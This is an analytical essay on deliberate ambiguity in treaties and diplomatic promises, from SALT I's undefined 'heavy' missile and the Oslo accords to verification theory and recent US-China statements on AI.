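Fischhendler (2008), in *When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive*, studied how the two governments carried out the annex. He found that when politics and rainfall were both unstable, clarifying the text went from a technical matter between two water authorities to part of a wider political argument, and became much harder. The difficulty also rose nonlinearly. Once a disagreement passed a certain threshold, it could quickly become a conflict, although there were early signs officials could look for.

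This finding is more useful than a general verdict for or against ambiguity, because it suggests that a dispute may be easy to settle in one month and hard to settle in the next. But it comes from one treaty, and Fischhendler had no similar pair of countries with a clearer treaty for comparison. A fixed rule for droughts might have prevented the quarrel, but the two governments might not have signed the treaty at all if neither could have told its farmers in 1994 that they would lose water first.

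Israel and Jordan at least had a joint committee to oversee the annex and deal with later problems. According to *Water Diplomacy*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, it had three members from each government. At least one dispute still became public. JTA, a Jewish news agency, reported that it had led Jordan to suggest that Israel was trying to avoid its obligations. The governments resolved the dispute in about two weeks of meetings but did not announce how much water Israel would supply. They had settled a dispute over one ambiguity by leaving another, which presumably made the compromise easier to defend in both countries.

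### Resolutions 242 and 1441

UN Security Council Resolution 242 set no deadline for Israel to exchange occupied land for peace, so each Arab government could settle with Israel separately. Egypt did so in 1979 and got back all of Sinai except a small strip, which it recovered later. The resolution called for withdrawal from "territories" rather than "the territories", but this did not prevent a settlement because Egypt and Israel agreed on where their border should be. Israel and the Palestinians had no such agreement about the West Bank, and the resolution gave them no way to decide how much land "territories" covered.

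Resolution 1441 of 2002 had to work within weeks. Iraq had 30 days to declare its weapons programmes, inspectors were to report any obstruction at once, and American forces were already gathering in the region. In the model's terms, q was close to 1, and analysts could see this at the time. Brookings' *U.N.'s Iraq Vote Sets Stage for More Friction* predicted that if Iraq again denied having banned weapons, the United States and Britain would call this grounds for war and other Council members would probably disagree.

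Under Resolution 1441, the Council would "consider" any report of Iraqi obstruction, but the text left it ambiguous whether the Council also had to take a new decision. Britain argued that the Council had authorized force against Iraq in 1990, only suspended that authority at the 1991 ceasefire, and revived it by finding Iraq in "material breach". Opponents answered that the ceasefire had ended the authority, and that Resolution 1441 did not contain "all necessary means", the Council's customary phrase for permitting war.

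Byers adds that the two camps interpreted legal texts by different rules. The United States and Britain gave more weight to the Council's purpose, which was to disarm Iraq. Many other governments held that the Council authorizes force only when it says so. Each side could therefore believe its reading was correct. To predict how a partner will use an ambiguous clause, negotiators need to know how its lawyers interpret texts as well as what its diplomats said during the talks.

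The resolution did not prevent the war, but Byers thinks it may still have done some good. Inspectors returned to Iraq after four years, which raised a slight possibility of full compliance. He also argues that the French and Russian governments feared an invasion with a doubtful legal basis less than one justified by a broad claim of self-defence against future threats. Such a claim might have weakened the rules on force for everyone and pushed the Council aside. The ambiguous resolution gave Washington a narrower excuse, so Byers describes accepting it as "legal damage control". The argument is ingenious but hard to test, because nobody can observe the war that would have followed without the resolution.

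The costs are easier to see. War came about four months after the vote. Council members then worded later resolutions on Iraq very tightly so that nobody could claim the Council had retroactively approved the invasion. The quarrel over one ambiguous resolution had made governments more suspicious of the next. In his later article, *Still agreeing to disagree*, Byers nevertheless rejects the description of deliberate ambiguity in Council resolutions as a "design weakness". He is right that drafters often choose ambiguity knowingly, but it can still be a bad choice.

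### Weapons in Northern Ireland, land in the West Bank

Negotiators used ambiguity in two peace agreements of the 1990s, and it did far more damage in one than in the other.

The Good Friday Agreement of April 1998 ended most of the violence in Northern Ireland between unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, and republicans, who want a united Ireland. The hardest remaining issue was disarming the Irish Republican Army (IRA). The parties promised to use "any influence they may have" to get all paramilitary groups to disarm within two years of the referendums on the agreement. This wording let Sinn Féin, the political party linked to the IRA, say that it had promised only to try. Unionists maintained that Sinn Féin should not sit in government until the IRA began to disarm. On the day of the agreement, the British prime minister, Tony Blair, gave the unionist leader David Trimble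 a letter saying that in his government's view disarmament should begin "straight away", a position republicans had not accepted.

The dispute came quickly. The parties did not form a joint government until December 1999, and Britain suspended it ten weeks later because the IRA had given up no weapons. The IRA first put some arms out of use in October 2001, after the two-year deadline had passed, and an independent international commission reported in September 2005 that the IRA had finished disarming. A second long suspension lasted from October 2002 until May 2007. The ambiguity also hurt Trimble's party, which lost voters to a harder-line unionist party that had opposed the agreement. But the main ceasefires held, and the joint government was restored.

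The Oslo accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began with a declaration of principles in September 1993. The negotiators postponed the central issues of borders, Jerusalem, refugees and Israeli settlements to later talks, due to finish by May 1999. An article in The Generation describes the hope that reciprocal gestures would gradually build trust in the meantime. In the second main agreement, in 1995, each side promised to take no step that would "change the status" of the West Bank and Gaza before those talks ended. Palestinians read this as a ban on expanding settlements, while Israel read it as a ban on annexing the land or declaring a state, a reading that left it free to build. The number of settlers in the West Bank, excluding East Jerusalem, grew from about 110,000 in 1993 to about 190,000 in 2000.

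Israelis also accused the Palestinian leadership of bad faith. It had promised to prevent terrorism, but suicide bombings in early 1996 persuaded many Israelis that it was unable or unwilling to do so. The final talks failed in July 2000, and a Palestinian uprising began that September.

The most important difference is whether delay changed the likely outcome. The IRA's delay in giving up its hidden weapons frustrated unionists, but it did not take away what they most wanted, because the parties had clearly agreed that Northern Ireland would stay in the United Kingdom until a majority voted to leave. In the West Bank, Israel was building on the land that the two sides were supposed to be negotiating over. Each year of delay made a later withdrawal harder and weakened the Palestinians' position, under an agreement meant to keep the question open.

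The two deals also differed in how the parties could handle a breach. In Northern Ireland, both sides accepted an independent commission to decide whether the IRA had disarmed. Britain could suspend the joint government without ending the agreement, which gave unionists a remedy short of abandoning it. The Oslo negotiators provided for joint committees, and for arbitration if both sides agreed to it, but neither side could make the other accept an outside ruling on settlements or security. The available responses were to stop talking, delay a withdrawal or use force.

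Political circumstances also contributed to the different outcomes. An Israeli extremist murdered Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995, and the government elected the next year had opposed the accords. In Northern Ireland, the friendly British and Irish governments worked together on the deal for years, and voters approved it by a large majority. Dissident republicans killed 29 people in Omagh in August 1998, but the attack strengthened support for the peace. Clearer terms on settlements might have helped at Oslo, but they might equally have stopped Israel or the Palestinians from signing.

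### The talks that left no text

Most of this research is based on agreements that were reached. When negotiators try ambiguous wording and still fail to agree, they seldom leave a text to study, and scholars rarely hear of the attempt. The failed talks at Rambouillet are well known only because a war followed. Suppose diplomats try ambiguous wording in 100 negotiations, 50 of them produce a text, and 30 of those texts last. A historian who studies only the texts will find a success rate of 60 percent, although the rate for all attempts is 30 percent.

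Ambiguity can also look more harmful than it is. Negotiators save open wording for their worst disagreements, so ambiguous agreements would probably break down more often than clear ones even if the wording did no harm. Linos and Pegram avoided this problem by choosing a text whose wording was accidental, but their comparison could include only countries that had created an institution. When they looked at a dozen countries that had not, they concluded that different wording would have changed nothing in most of them, because of civil war, dictatorship or isolation. They found tentative evidence that Pakistan, Iran and China were exceptions and might have acted sooner if the firm recommendations had been more flexible. Firm wording may therefore have produced better institutions in the countries that took part while keeping a few important countries out.

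Whether ambiguity seems to have helped also depends on when scholars judge it. YaleGlobal cited the Minsk agreement on eastern Ukraine as an example of beneficial ambiguity. The 2015 text required "all foreign armed formations" to leave Ukraine, but Russia denied having any there. The agreement reduced the fighting for several years, so a study that ended in 2019 could count it as a partial success. That judgment was no longer possible after Russia launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022.

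No method fully corrects for these biases. A better study would start with the disputed points in negotiations, including failed ones, and follow every point, whether the parties settled it clearly, left it open or gave up on it. Researchers could do this for older cases using diplomatic archives, but none of the studies above does.

### Conditions the studies share

In the cases that went well, the parties could carry out the rest of the deal without settling the ambiguous point. Egypt and Israel could settle Sinai without agreeing on the West Bank, and Northern Ireland's parties could release prisoners and reform the police while they argued about weapons. Linos and Pegram's findings imply that the rest of the deal also has to be firm, because governments put their effort into the duties that others can check.

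Ambiguity also helps only when the unresolved point can wait. A drought forced Israel and Jordan to apply an ambiguous clause they had hoped to leave alone, and inspectors' reports forced the Security Council to do the same. A long delay is tolerable only if neither side can use it to take what is in dispute, a condition the Oslo accords did not meet.

There is less evidence on what the parties should do once a dispute begins. The water treaty and the Good Friday Agreement each had a standing body that could deal with complaints, and both agreements survived, but these are only two cases. Fischhendler's finding about thresholds suggests that such a body is most useful early on, while the question is still technical and neither government has taken a public position that would be embarrassing to abandon.

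## What happens when an ambiguous promise has to be verified?

On May 26, 1972, three months after the Shanghai Communiqué, President Nixon signed two arms control agreements in Moscow. They came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), and Kissinger again took over much of the final bargaining. One agreement contained a term that the two governments had failed to define, and by 1975 American critics were accusing the Soviets of cheating on that agreement.

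### The "heavy" missile

In the five-year Interim Agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to start building new silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), though they could still modernize and replace the missiles they had. Washington worried about the SS-9, then the largest Soviet missile, and wanted to keep weapons of that class out of silos built for smaller ones, according to a summary published by the Aerospace Corporation (2021). Article II bars both sides from converting launchers for "light" ICBMs into launchers for "heavy" ones, but it defines neither word (Federation of American Scientists, *Interim Agreement*, 1972).

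American negotiators pressed for a definition of a heavy missile, but the Soviets refused and the summit was close. On May 19 Kissinger (1972) told Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator in Helsinki, that Moscow was complaining about delays and that Nixon wanted a final agreement by May 24. The definition was one of the points still open. At the summit on May 23, Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, suggested that a limit on silos would limit the missiles too. "You cannot put large missiles into small holes," he said, according to a transcript quoted in *SALT and the Classic Era of Arms Control* (Aftergood, 2010). Kissinger answered that it was more complicated than that.

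The negotiators had agreed that silo dimensions would not be "significantly increased". Brezhnev had called the word "significantly" meaningless, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations*. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, accepted a limit of 10 to 15 percent on any increase, and both delegations recorded it as a common understanding on the day of signing.

According to the White House record, the Soviet side floated a formula at the summit that would have ruled out a significant increase in "either silo or missile", but the final text covers only silos and sets no limit on the missile itself. Smith therefore made a unilateral statement on May 26. He said the United States would consider any ICBM "heavy" if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light ICBM then in service, and that it expected the Soviets to take this into account.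 The Soviets had already told the Americans that they did not agree. A Soviet speaker at the summit had also asked what kind of agreement needed unilateral statements to explain it.

The largest light missile in 1972 was the Soviet SS-11, which the SS-19 replaced. The volumes below come from the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), and the warhead numbers come from Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008).

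| | SS-11 | American limit for a "light" missile | SS-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume in cubic metres | 69 | 70 | About 100 |
| Compared with the SS-11 | – | 1 percent larger | 45 percent larger |
| Warheads | 1 on the original version | No limit | 6, each with its own target |

The SS-19 was plainly heavy by the American definition. Podvig, who worked from Soviet archives, counts 60 of them in 1975 and 360 in 1984, when they could carry 2,160 warheads. He dates the start of the missile's development to 1970. The Soviets' refusal to define "heavy" two years later was therefore probably deliberate, because the American definition would have ruled out a weapon they were already designing.

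The limit on silo dimensions allowed larger increases in volume than it appeared to. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so making it 15 percent wider increases its volume by 32 percent (1.15² = 1.32). If it also becomes 15 percent deeper, the increase is 52 percent (1.15³ = 1.52). Paul Nitze, a member of the American delegation, told Congress that the Soviets could enlarge only one dimension, but the common understanding does not include this condition. American intelligence found no silos that exceeded the limit, but the Soviets had fitted a much larger missile into silos of permitted size.

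### Who broke what?

Critics charged the Soviets with violating SALT I. In a report printed with the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the State Department wrote that the size of the SS-19 was "not a violation" and that the Soviets had openly rejected the American definition. The strategist Colin Gray, a critic of the agreement, had reached the same conclusion. The Heritage Foundation quotes him as saying that the Soviets were violating only "a unilateral American understanding".

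Some of the anger was directed at Kissinger, who had told Congress in 1972 that the rule on silos was a safeguard against larger missiles. *Safeguard in SALT*, an attack on him from the period, replied that the agreement contained no such safeguard. Its proof was that the American delegation would otherwise not have needed to make its statement. The criticism was fair, because Kissinger had described what he hoped the Soviets would do as if it were part of the agreement.

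Washington made a similar statement about ICBMs on mobile launchers, which it had failed to get the Soviets to ban. When the Soviets later deployed the mobile SS-20, a press report in the Ford Presidential Library described the deployment as consistent with SALT I but added that it "does violate a U.S. unilateral declaration". The Soviets had never accepted that declaration, so they could not violate it. The Americans had understood this principle in May 1972, when the Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, declared that Moscow would have the right to build more missile submarines if America's allies did, and Smith twice rejected the statement. If such unilateral statements were binding, Semenov's would have bound the United States on submarines.

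The two governments defined "heavy" in the SALT II treaty of 1979, after leaving the point open in a draft as late as November 1975. The treaty text, reproduced in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, defines a heavy ICBM as one that exceeds the heaviest light ICBM already deployed, in launch weight or in the weight it can deliver. The heaviest light ICBM was the Soviet SS-19, so after seven years of argument a Soviet missile became the standard for "light". The negotiators also limited growth in silo volume to 32 percent, the increase that comes from making a silo 15 percent wider.

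The military harm was smaller than Americans feared. Many believed that the new Soviet missiles could soon destroy nearly all American ICBMs in their silos. Podvig finds that US intelligence had greatly overestimated the missiles' accuracy, and that the Soviet force barely reached that capability in 1991, about ten years later than predicted. A stricter definition would not have removed the threat, because SALT I did not limit the number of warheads per missile.

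### Why the device worked in Shanghai

Kissinger had used a unilateral statement successfully in February 1972, when he told reporters in Shanghai that the American defence treaty with Taipei was still in force. He was describing what the United States would do, which didn't require Beijing's agreement. The American delegation's statement in May was about what the Soviets should do, so it depended on Moscow, which had refused.

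The disagreement over missiles was also more urgent. Soviet engineers were already settling the dimensions of the SS-19, so the meaning of "heavy" was bound to matter within the life of a five-year agreement, whereas neither Beijing nor Washington had to act on Taiwan's sovereignty in the next few years. Beijing could also disregard an American statement about Taiwan, but if Moscow disregarded the statement on missiles, Washington would call it cheating.

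Even so, the undefined term did not ruin SALT I. The freeze on new silos held, and each side could count the other's silos by satellite. The 1979 report also describes a breach that caused far less trouble than the SS-19. The two governments had worked out detailed procedures for dismantling old launchers when new submarines replaced them. By early 1976 the Soviets should have finished dismantling 51 launchers, but they had not finished 41 of them. They admitted this in the joint consultative commission before the Americans could raise it. They promised to finish by June 1, accepted an American demand not to begin sea trials of more replacement submarines before then, and kept both promises.

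The SS-19 was far more important than those 41 obsolete launchers, yet the Soviets admitted a violation only over the launchers. They had accepted the procedures in writing and could not claim to have read them differently. A government can prove a violation only if the other side has agreed on what the promise means. Without that agreement, better surveillance gives both sides a clearer picture of the disputed conduct but does not settle whether it was a violation.

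Numerical limits help, but the parties must also agree on how to count. Shortly before the summit, the Soviets had not accepted the American definition of submarine launchers "under construction", according to a delegation report published by the State Department. The negotiators instead gave the Soviets a ceiling of 62 modern missile submarines. In 1978 the Heritage Foundation objected that 64 were at sea, and the Carter administration answered that the extra two had not begun sea trials and did not yet count.

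### A radar whose purpose nobody could see

The other Moscow agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited defences against missiles. Its negotiators worried about large radars, because a country could use a network of them to guide interceptors across its whole territory. So they allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. But they exempted large radars "for the purposes of tracking objects in outer space".

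In 1983 American satellites found the Soviets building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was some 750 kilometres from the nearest border and faced northeast across thousands of kilometres of Soviet land. The United States said it was an early-warning radar in a place where such radars were forbidden, while the Soviets said it was for tracking spacecraft. A radar that can detect approaching warheads can also track satellites, so photographs of the building could not settle the dispute.

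The American case was strong because the radar closely resembled known Soviet early-warning radars, and its position suited early warning much better than tracking satellites. Reagan told Congress in January 1984 that it was almost certainly a violation, and a year later he called it a violation without qualification. The Soviets kept to their account even after they let members of Congress visit the unfinished site in 1987. In October 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar had openly violated the treaty. In this case the two governments agreed on the rule, but the exception depended on the radar's purpose, which gave Moscow a defence that it kept up for six years and abandoned only under a new leadership.

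Washington benefited from a similar loophole. In the Interim Agreement, each side had promised not to use "deliberate concealment measures" against the other's satellites. From 1973, the Americans put shelters of about 2,700 square feet over some of their silos during construction work. The Soviets complained of concealment, and the Americans said the shelters only kept out the weather. Both could be right, because a shelter built to keep out the weather also hides what is under it. The Americans halved the size of the shelters in 1977 and stopped using them in May 1979. In SALT II, the two sides then solved the problem by judging shelters on their effect instead of their purpose, and banned any shelter over a silo that "impedes verification", as the State Department's report explains.

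### The 1985 reinterpretation

The later dispute over new technologies was about the rule itself. Article V of the ABM Treaty banned the development and testing of missile defences based in space, at sea, in the air or on mobile launchers. In a separate agreed statement, the two sides said that if defences "based on other physical principles", such as lasers, were "created in the future", limits on them would be "subject to discussion".

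For thirteen years American officials had publicly said that the ban in Article V also covered lasers. That reading was inconvenient for Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme announced in 1983 to develop a shield against missiles. In October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced that the treaty allowed the development and testing of defences based on new principles, even in space. The argument depended on how the two passages fit together.

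| | Traditional reading | Reading of October 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Which defences Article V covers | All, whatever their technology | Those that use the technology of 1972 |
| What the agreed statement does | Adds a duty to discuss new fixed, land-based systems before deploying them | Sets the only rule for new technologies |
| Testing a laser weapon in space | Banned | Allowed |

Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued from the secret negotiating record that the Soviets had never clearly accepted a ban on testing future technologies, so the ban did not bind the United States either. Moscow had made much the same argument about the SS-19, but Sofaer's was weaker. The Soviets had told the Americans in 1972 that they rejected the definition of "heavy", whereas the administration was rejecting an interpretation that its predecessors had given the Senate. Senator Sam Nunn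 reviewed the record in 1987 and concluded that it supported the traditional interpretation.

The reinterpretation had little practical effect. Secretary of State Shultz announced within days that the programme would follow the traditional reading, although he called the new one fully justified. Congress later enforced this through its control of funding, and the Clinton administration formally returned to the old reading in 1993. But the Soviets had learned that an American president could reinterpret a rule they thought was settled. Satellites might have detected a laser test in space, but that would not have settled whether the treaty allowed it.

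An agreement can survive much disagreement about its purpose. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that supporters of the ABM Treaty used it to pursue disarmament, stability and American advantage all at once. According to *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), the US and Soviet governments also meant different things by "strategic stability" during the Reagan years, and each used the phrase to argue against the other's weapons. The phrase could remain rhetorical because no inspector had to apply it to a missile or a radar.

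### Two promises from September 2015

On September 25, 2015, Xi Jinping and President Obama announced a commitment on cyber theft during Xi's state visit to Washington. Xi also spoke about the Spratly Islands, a disputed group in the South China Sea where China had been building artificial islands. China has not published a separate definition of the cyber commitment, so the Chinese reading in the table is what outside analysts suspect.

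| | Cyber theft | Spratly Islands |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A commitment that both governments announced | A remark by Xi at a press conference |
| Operative words | Neither government will "conduct or knowingly support" theft of intellectual property "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors" | China "does not intend to pursue militarization" |
| American reading | Spying for national security may continue, but stealing for companies must stop | China will put no weapons on the islands |
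| Chinese reading | Theft that serves defence or state security falls outside the promise | Defensive equipment is not militarization |
| What outsiders can see | Break-ins, and sometimes who did them | Runways, guns and missiles |
| What they cannot settle | Why the thief wanted the data and who received it | Which equipment counts as military |

The cyber promise may have reduced hacking at first, but it cannot explain the whole decline. In early 2013, the security company FireEye counted about 60 break-ins a month by groups it believed were based in China. By May 2016 it counted fewer than 10 a month. The fall had begun by mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. The United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014 and threatened sanctions shortly before Xi's visit. Xi was also reorganizing the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which may have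 stopped officers from hacking for private profit. The true fall was probably smaller than the measured one, because FireEye could count only the break-ins it found, and some of the work passed from the army to more careful hackers connected with the Ministry of State Security.

By late 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken the 2015 agreement. In December the Justice Department charged two men with stealing from technology companies for China's Ministry of State Security over many years, and China denied the accusation. To prove a breach, Washington had to show who stole the data and that the Chinese government meant to help a business. That is especially hard when a state-owned company makes both airliners and fighter jets, because the same stolen engine design can serve both. If the hacker was a contractor, Beijing could also deny having "knowingly" supported the theft.

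The promise still had some value. It gave the Chinese government a reason to restrain hackers who had become an embarrassment, and it gave American officials a standard that Beijing had publicly accepted. It might have brought a year or two of better behaviour, but it provided no way to tell when that period had ended.

In the Spratlys, the facts were much easier to establish. By the end of 2016, commercial satellite images showed anti-aircraft guns on all seven of China's artificial islands, and in 2018 American officials reported anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on three of them. The Pentagon called this a violation of Xi's promise and withdrew China's invitation to a large naval exercise. Beijing did not deny arming the islands, but said that every country had a right to defend its territory and accused the United States of militarizing the area with its warships.

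China's definition is hard to take seriously once it covers anti-ship missiles. But the Americans had also overstated what Xi said. He had described an intention, which a government can change, and he had mentioned only the Spratlys. In February 2016, after China put missiles on an island in the Paracels, another group farther north, Secretary of State John Kerry recalled Xi saying that China would not militarize the South China Sea. Before publicizing the promise in 2015, American officials could have asked whether a runway, a radar or a gun would count as militarization, though they might not have liked the answer.

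### Seeing enough without seeing too much

Inspections can sometimes solve a problem of evidence, but governments seldom allow them. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle is a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors must see enough to detect cheating, but not so much that their government could use what they learn to attack or outbuild the inspected state.

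In their model, one state may arm in secret and the other tries to catch it. A deal without inspections holds if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, at which point everybody learns of it, and τ is the chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates, which the cheater can lose, and G is what a successful cheater gains compared with being punished. k is the cost of the attempt, and δ is how much a state values the next period relative to this one. The left side is the cheater's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

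Coe and Vaynman assume that both states can recognize cheating when they see it. That assumption fails when a term is unclear. If only a share *a* of detected cheating is clear enough to punish, the left side is multiplied by *a*. With the invented values δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, S = 2, G = 5 and k = 0.1, the expected gain from cheating is 0.8.

| Wording | Chance of detection (τ) | Share clear enough to punish (a) | Expected loss from cheating | Does the deal hold? |
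|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.5 | 1 | 1.08 | Yes |
| Unclear | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.43 | No |
| Unclear | 1 | 0.4 | 0.72 | No |

A detection rate of about 31 percent would be enough with clear wording, but even perfect surveillance fails with the unclear wording in the last row. The SS-19 was close to this case, since the Americans could see and measure the missile but could not call it a breach. The original model also excludes false alarms, but unclear terms regularly produce them because each side can see a violation in conduct that the other honestly believes is allowed.

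A government can retaliate without proving a violation to the other side, but a partner that believes it has kept the agreement will treat the retaliation as the first breach. Beijing and Washington each do this in their dispute over arms sales to Taiwan.

Unclear terms also make inspections more dangerous for the inspected state. If nobody has settled what is forbidden, inspectors have reason to ask for access to everything. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had completely given up its banned weapons programmes. Inspectors asked to see Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that hid the programmes. That office also guarded Saddam, whom Washington was trying to overthrow. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq obstructed inspectors mainly to protect the regime. Americans took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which Iraq no longer had.

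The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how exact terms can make verification easier. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realized that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The negotiators later settled on more limited inspections. At one Soviet missile plant, American inspectors could use a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the gate was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. This worked because the treaty identified the banned missiles precisely, rather than banning any that were "destabilizing", which no sensor could have detected.

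The theory explains some cases better than others. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West and cuts in military spending, and he might have accepted inspections in 1987 even if they had carried more risk. But the trade-off also appears in negotiations between the world wars, when Britain opposed inspections partly to hide how few supplies its forces had. The exception was warships, which governments could limit without inspectors because a battleship takes years to build and is very hard to hide.

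### When the same technology has civilian uses

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined how easily an observer can tell the military use of 24 military technologies from their civilian use, and how widely armed forces and businesses use each one. A battleship is easy to identify as military, but when the two uses look alike, a state needs closer inspection to detect cheating. That inspection exposes more unrelated secrets if the technology is widely used.

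| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses look different | Long-range missiles in the 1970s: best prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with little or no intrusive inspection |
| The uses look alike | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

They call the bottom right corner a "dead zone". Countries can move in and out of it as technology and habits change. An attempt to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, partly because rockets for war and for space still looked too similar. By the 1970s the Americans and Soviets launched spacecraft from large open sites and kept their missiles in remote underground silos, so the two were easy to tell apart.

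Wording can have a similar effect. If negotiators ban a purpose, such as commercial advantage or militarization, inspectors must work out what the owner intends, and one of two identical objects can be legal while the other is illegal. Intentions matter much less if the ban covers an object or action that anyone can recognize. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows the risk of banning a purpose. It lets governments keep germs and toxins for "peaceful purposes" and has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built an enormous weapons programme.

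The 2015 promise on cyber theft looks like an exception to the dead zone, but it had no inspections and left both countries free to keep their hacking tools. Those terms probably made the promise possible to agree on and hard to enforce. Vaynman and Volpe's results are also limited because they studied whole weapons and the vehicles that carry them and left out components such as microprocessors. They expect that most of what they left out would fall into the dead zone too, but add that governments often have little reason to limit components.

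The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, written before the Beijing summit of May 2026, applies this pessimism to AI. The institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, advises the United States to talk to China but sign nothing. It argues that an AI research programme that keeps an agreement would look just like one that breaks it, and that AI has nothing inspectors can measure the way they can measure a warship's tonnage. This is a strong argument against a promise not to build "dangerous" AI, since the two governments could share every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is dangerous. The argument is weaker against narrower promises, such as a duty to report a specified kind of incident. The institute attributes the difficulty of verification to the technology, but the missile disputes show that it also depends on what the negotiators choose to promise.

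## What have the United States and China agreed about AI, and where do their words differ?

The United States and China have not signed a bilateral agreement on AI. Since 2023 they have joined one declaration with other countries, held a few talks and announced several understandings after their leaders met. Most of these understandings are recorded only in readouts and fact sheets, so readers have to compare the two governments' versions to see what both accepted.

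### From Bletchley to Geneva

In November 2023 Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed a joint declaration. They agreed that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through misuse or because people lose control of them. Each government would make its own policy, "recognising our approaches may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". That clause openly lets every government do as it likes, so it is not ambiguous, and the declaration contains no duty specific enough to break. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading companies to test new models before release.

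The word "safety" is hard to translate between English and Chinese. English speakers usually distinguish safety (protection from accidents) from security (protection from attackers), but Chinese uses *anquan* for both. A Chinese official who speaks of AI *anquan* may mean a model that escapes control, a theft of data or online content that the state considers dangerous. In 2024 the two countries co-sponsored each other's resolutions on AI in the UN General Assembly. The American resolution concerned "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, and the UN's Chinese version translated "secure" as *kekao*, which means reliable. This is the clearest case in the AI record of a difference that comes from translation, because nobody had an obvious reason to want it. It does little harm while governments are only affirming that safety is good.

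Two weeks after the Bletchley summit, President Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, and agreed to open government talks on AI. According to the White House readout, the talks were meant to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety. The Chinese readout listed the talks among several areas for dialogue and cooperation, without giving a purpose.

The talks took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. American officials had said beforehand that they would not negotiate over US controls on technology exports. Afterwards each government published its own account.

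| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who led the delegation | A White House technology official and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology | The head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
| Complaint about the other side | Misuse of AI, including by China | American restrictions on China's AI industry |
| Wider aim | Global agreement on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | A central role for the United Nations in governing AI |

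China also sent officials from its science and industry ministries and its internet regulator, so it had technical staff at the talks. But it put a specialist in relations with America in charge, which fits Geopolitechs' view that Beijing used the talks mainly to steady the overall relationship. The two governments made their different complaints deliberately and openly. These complaints resemble the separate statements of 1972, but the Geneva talks produced no joint document to include them in, and no second round followed.

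### One sentence on nuclear weapons

At their last meeting as presidents, in Lima on November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published this sentence, and a second one about developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", in nearly identical English. The close match is good evidence that officials had negotiated the text word by word.

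The sentence took about a year to negotiate. Before the Woodside summit, the South China Morning Post had reported that the leaders would pledge to keep AI out of the control of nuclear warheads, but they announced no such pledge. In July 2024 Beijing suspended its nuclear arms control talks with Washington in protest at arms sales to Taiwan. The two governments still agreed on the AI sentence, perhaps because it required little change from either. The United States had already promised in its 2022 nuclear policy review to keep humans in charge of decisions about using nuclear weapons, and there is no public evidence that China planned to do otherwise.

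The Lima wording is narrower than that earlier American promise. In 2022 Washington said it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear weapons, which would include some work on early warning and carrying out orders. In Lima the two leaders mentioned only the decision itself. The omission was probably deliberate, since American negotiators had broader language ready and did not get it into the text. It is less clear whether Beijing objected to the broader version or the Americans preferred simple wording that they could settle before Biden left office.

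People have since broadened the sentence by shortening it, as politicians did with the Taiwan formulas. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from May 2026, describes an agreement on maintaining human control over nuclear weapons, without the words about the decision to use them. According to the same article, Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, reads the commitment more narrowly. Sun considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to add detailed rules about risk.

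After Biden left office, the two governments went more than a year without formal talks on AI risks. In February 2025 China signed a declaration on AI at a summit in Paris, but the United States refused to. When Xi met Donald Trump in Busan, South Korea, that October, he named AI as one of several areas where the two countries could cooperate.

### A dialogue without an agreed purpose

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. China's Foreign Ministry announced that the two presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and would establish an intergovernmental dialogue, but gave no details of what the dialogue would cover, according to the newsletter. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, saying the coming talks on "AI protocols" were meant to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors". He called the talks one of the visit's three most important achievements.

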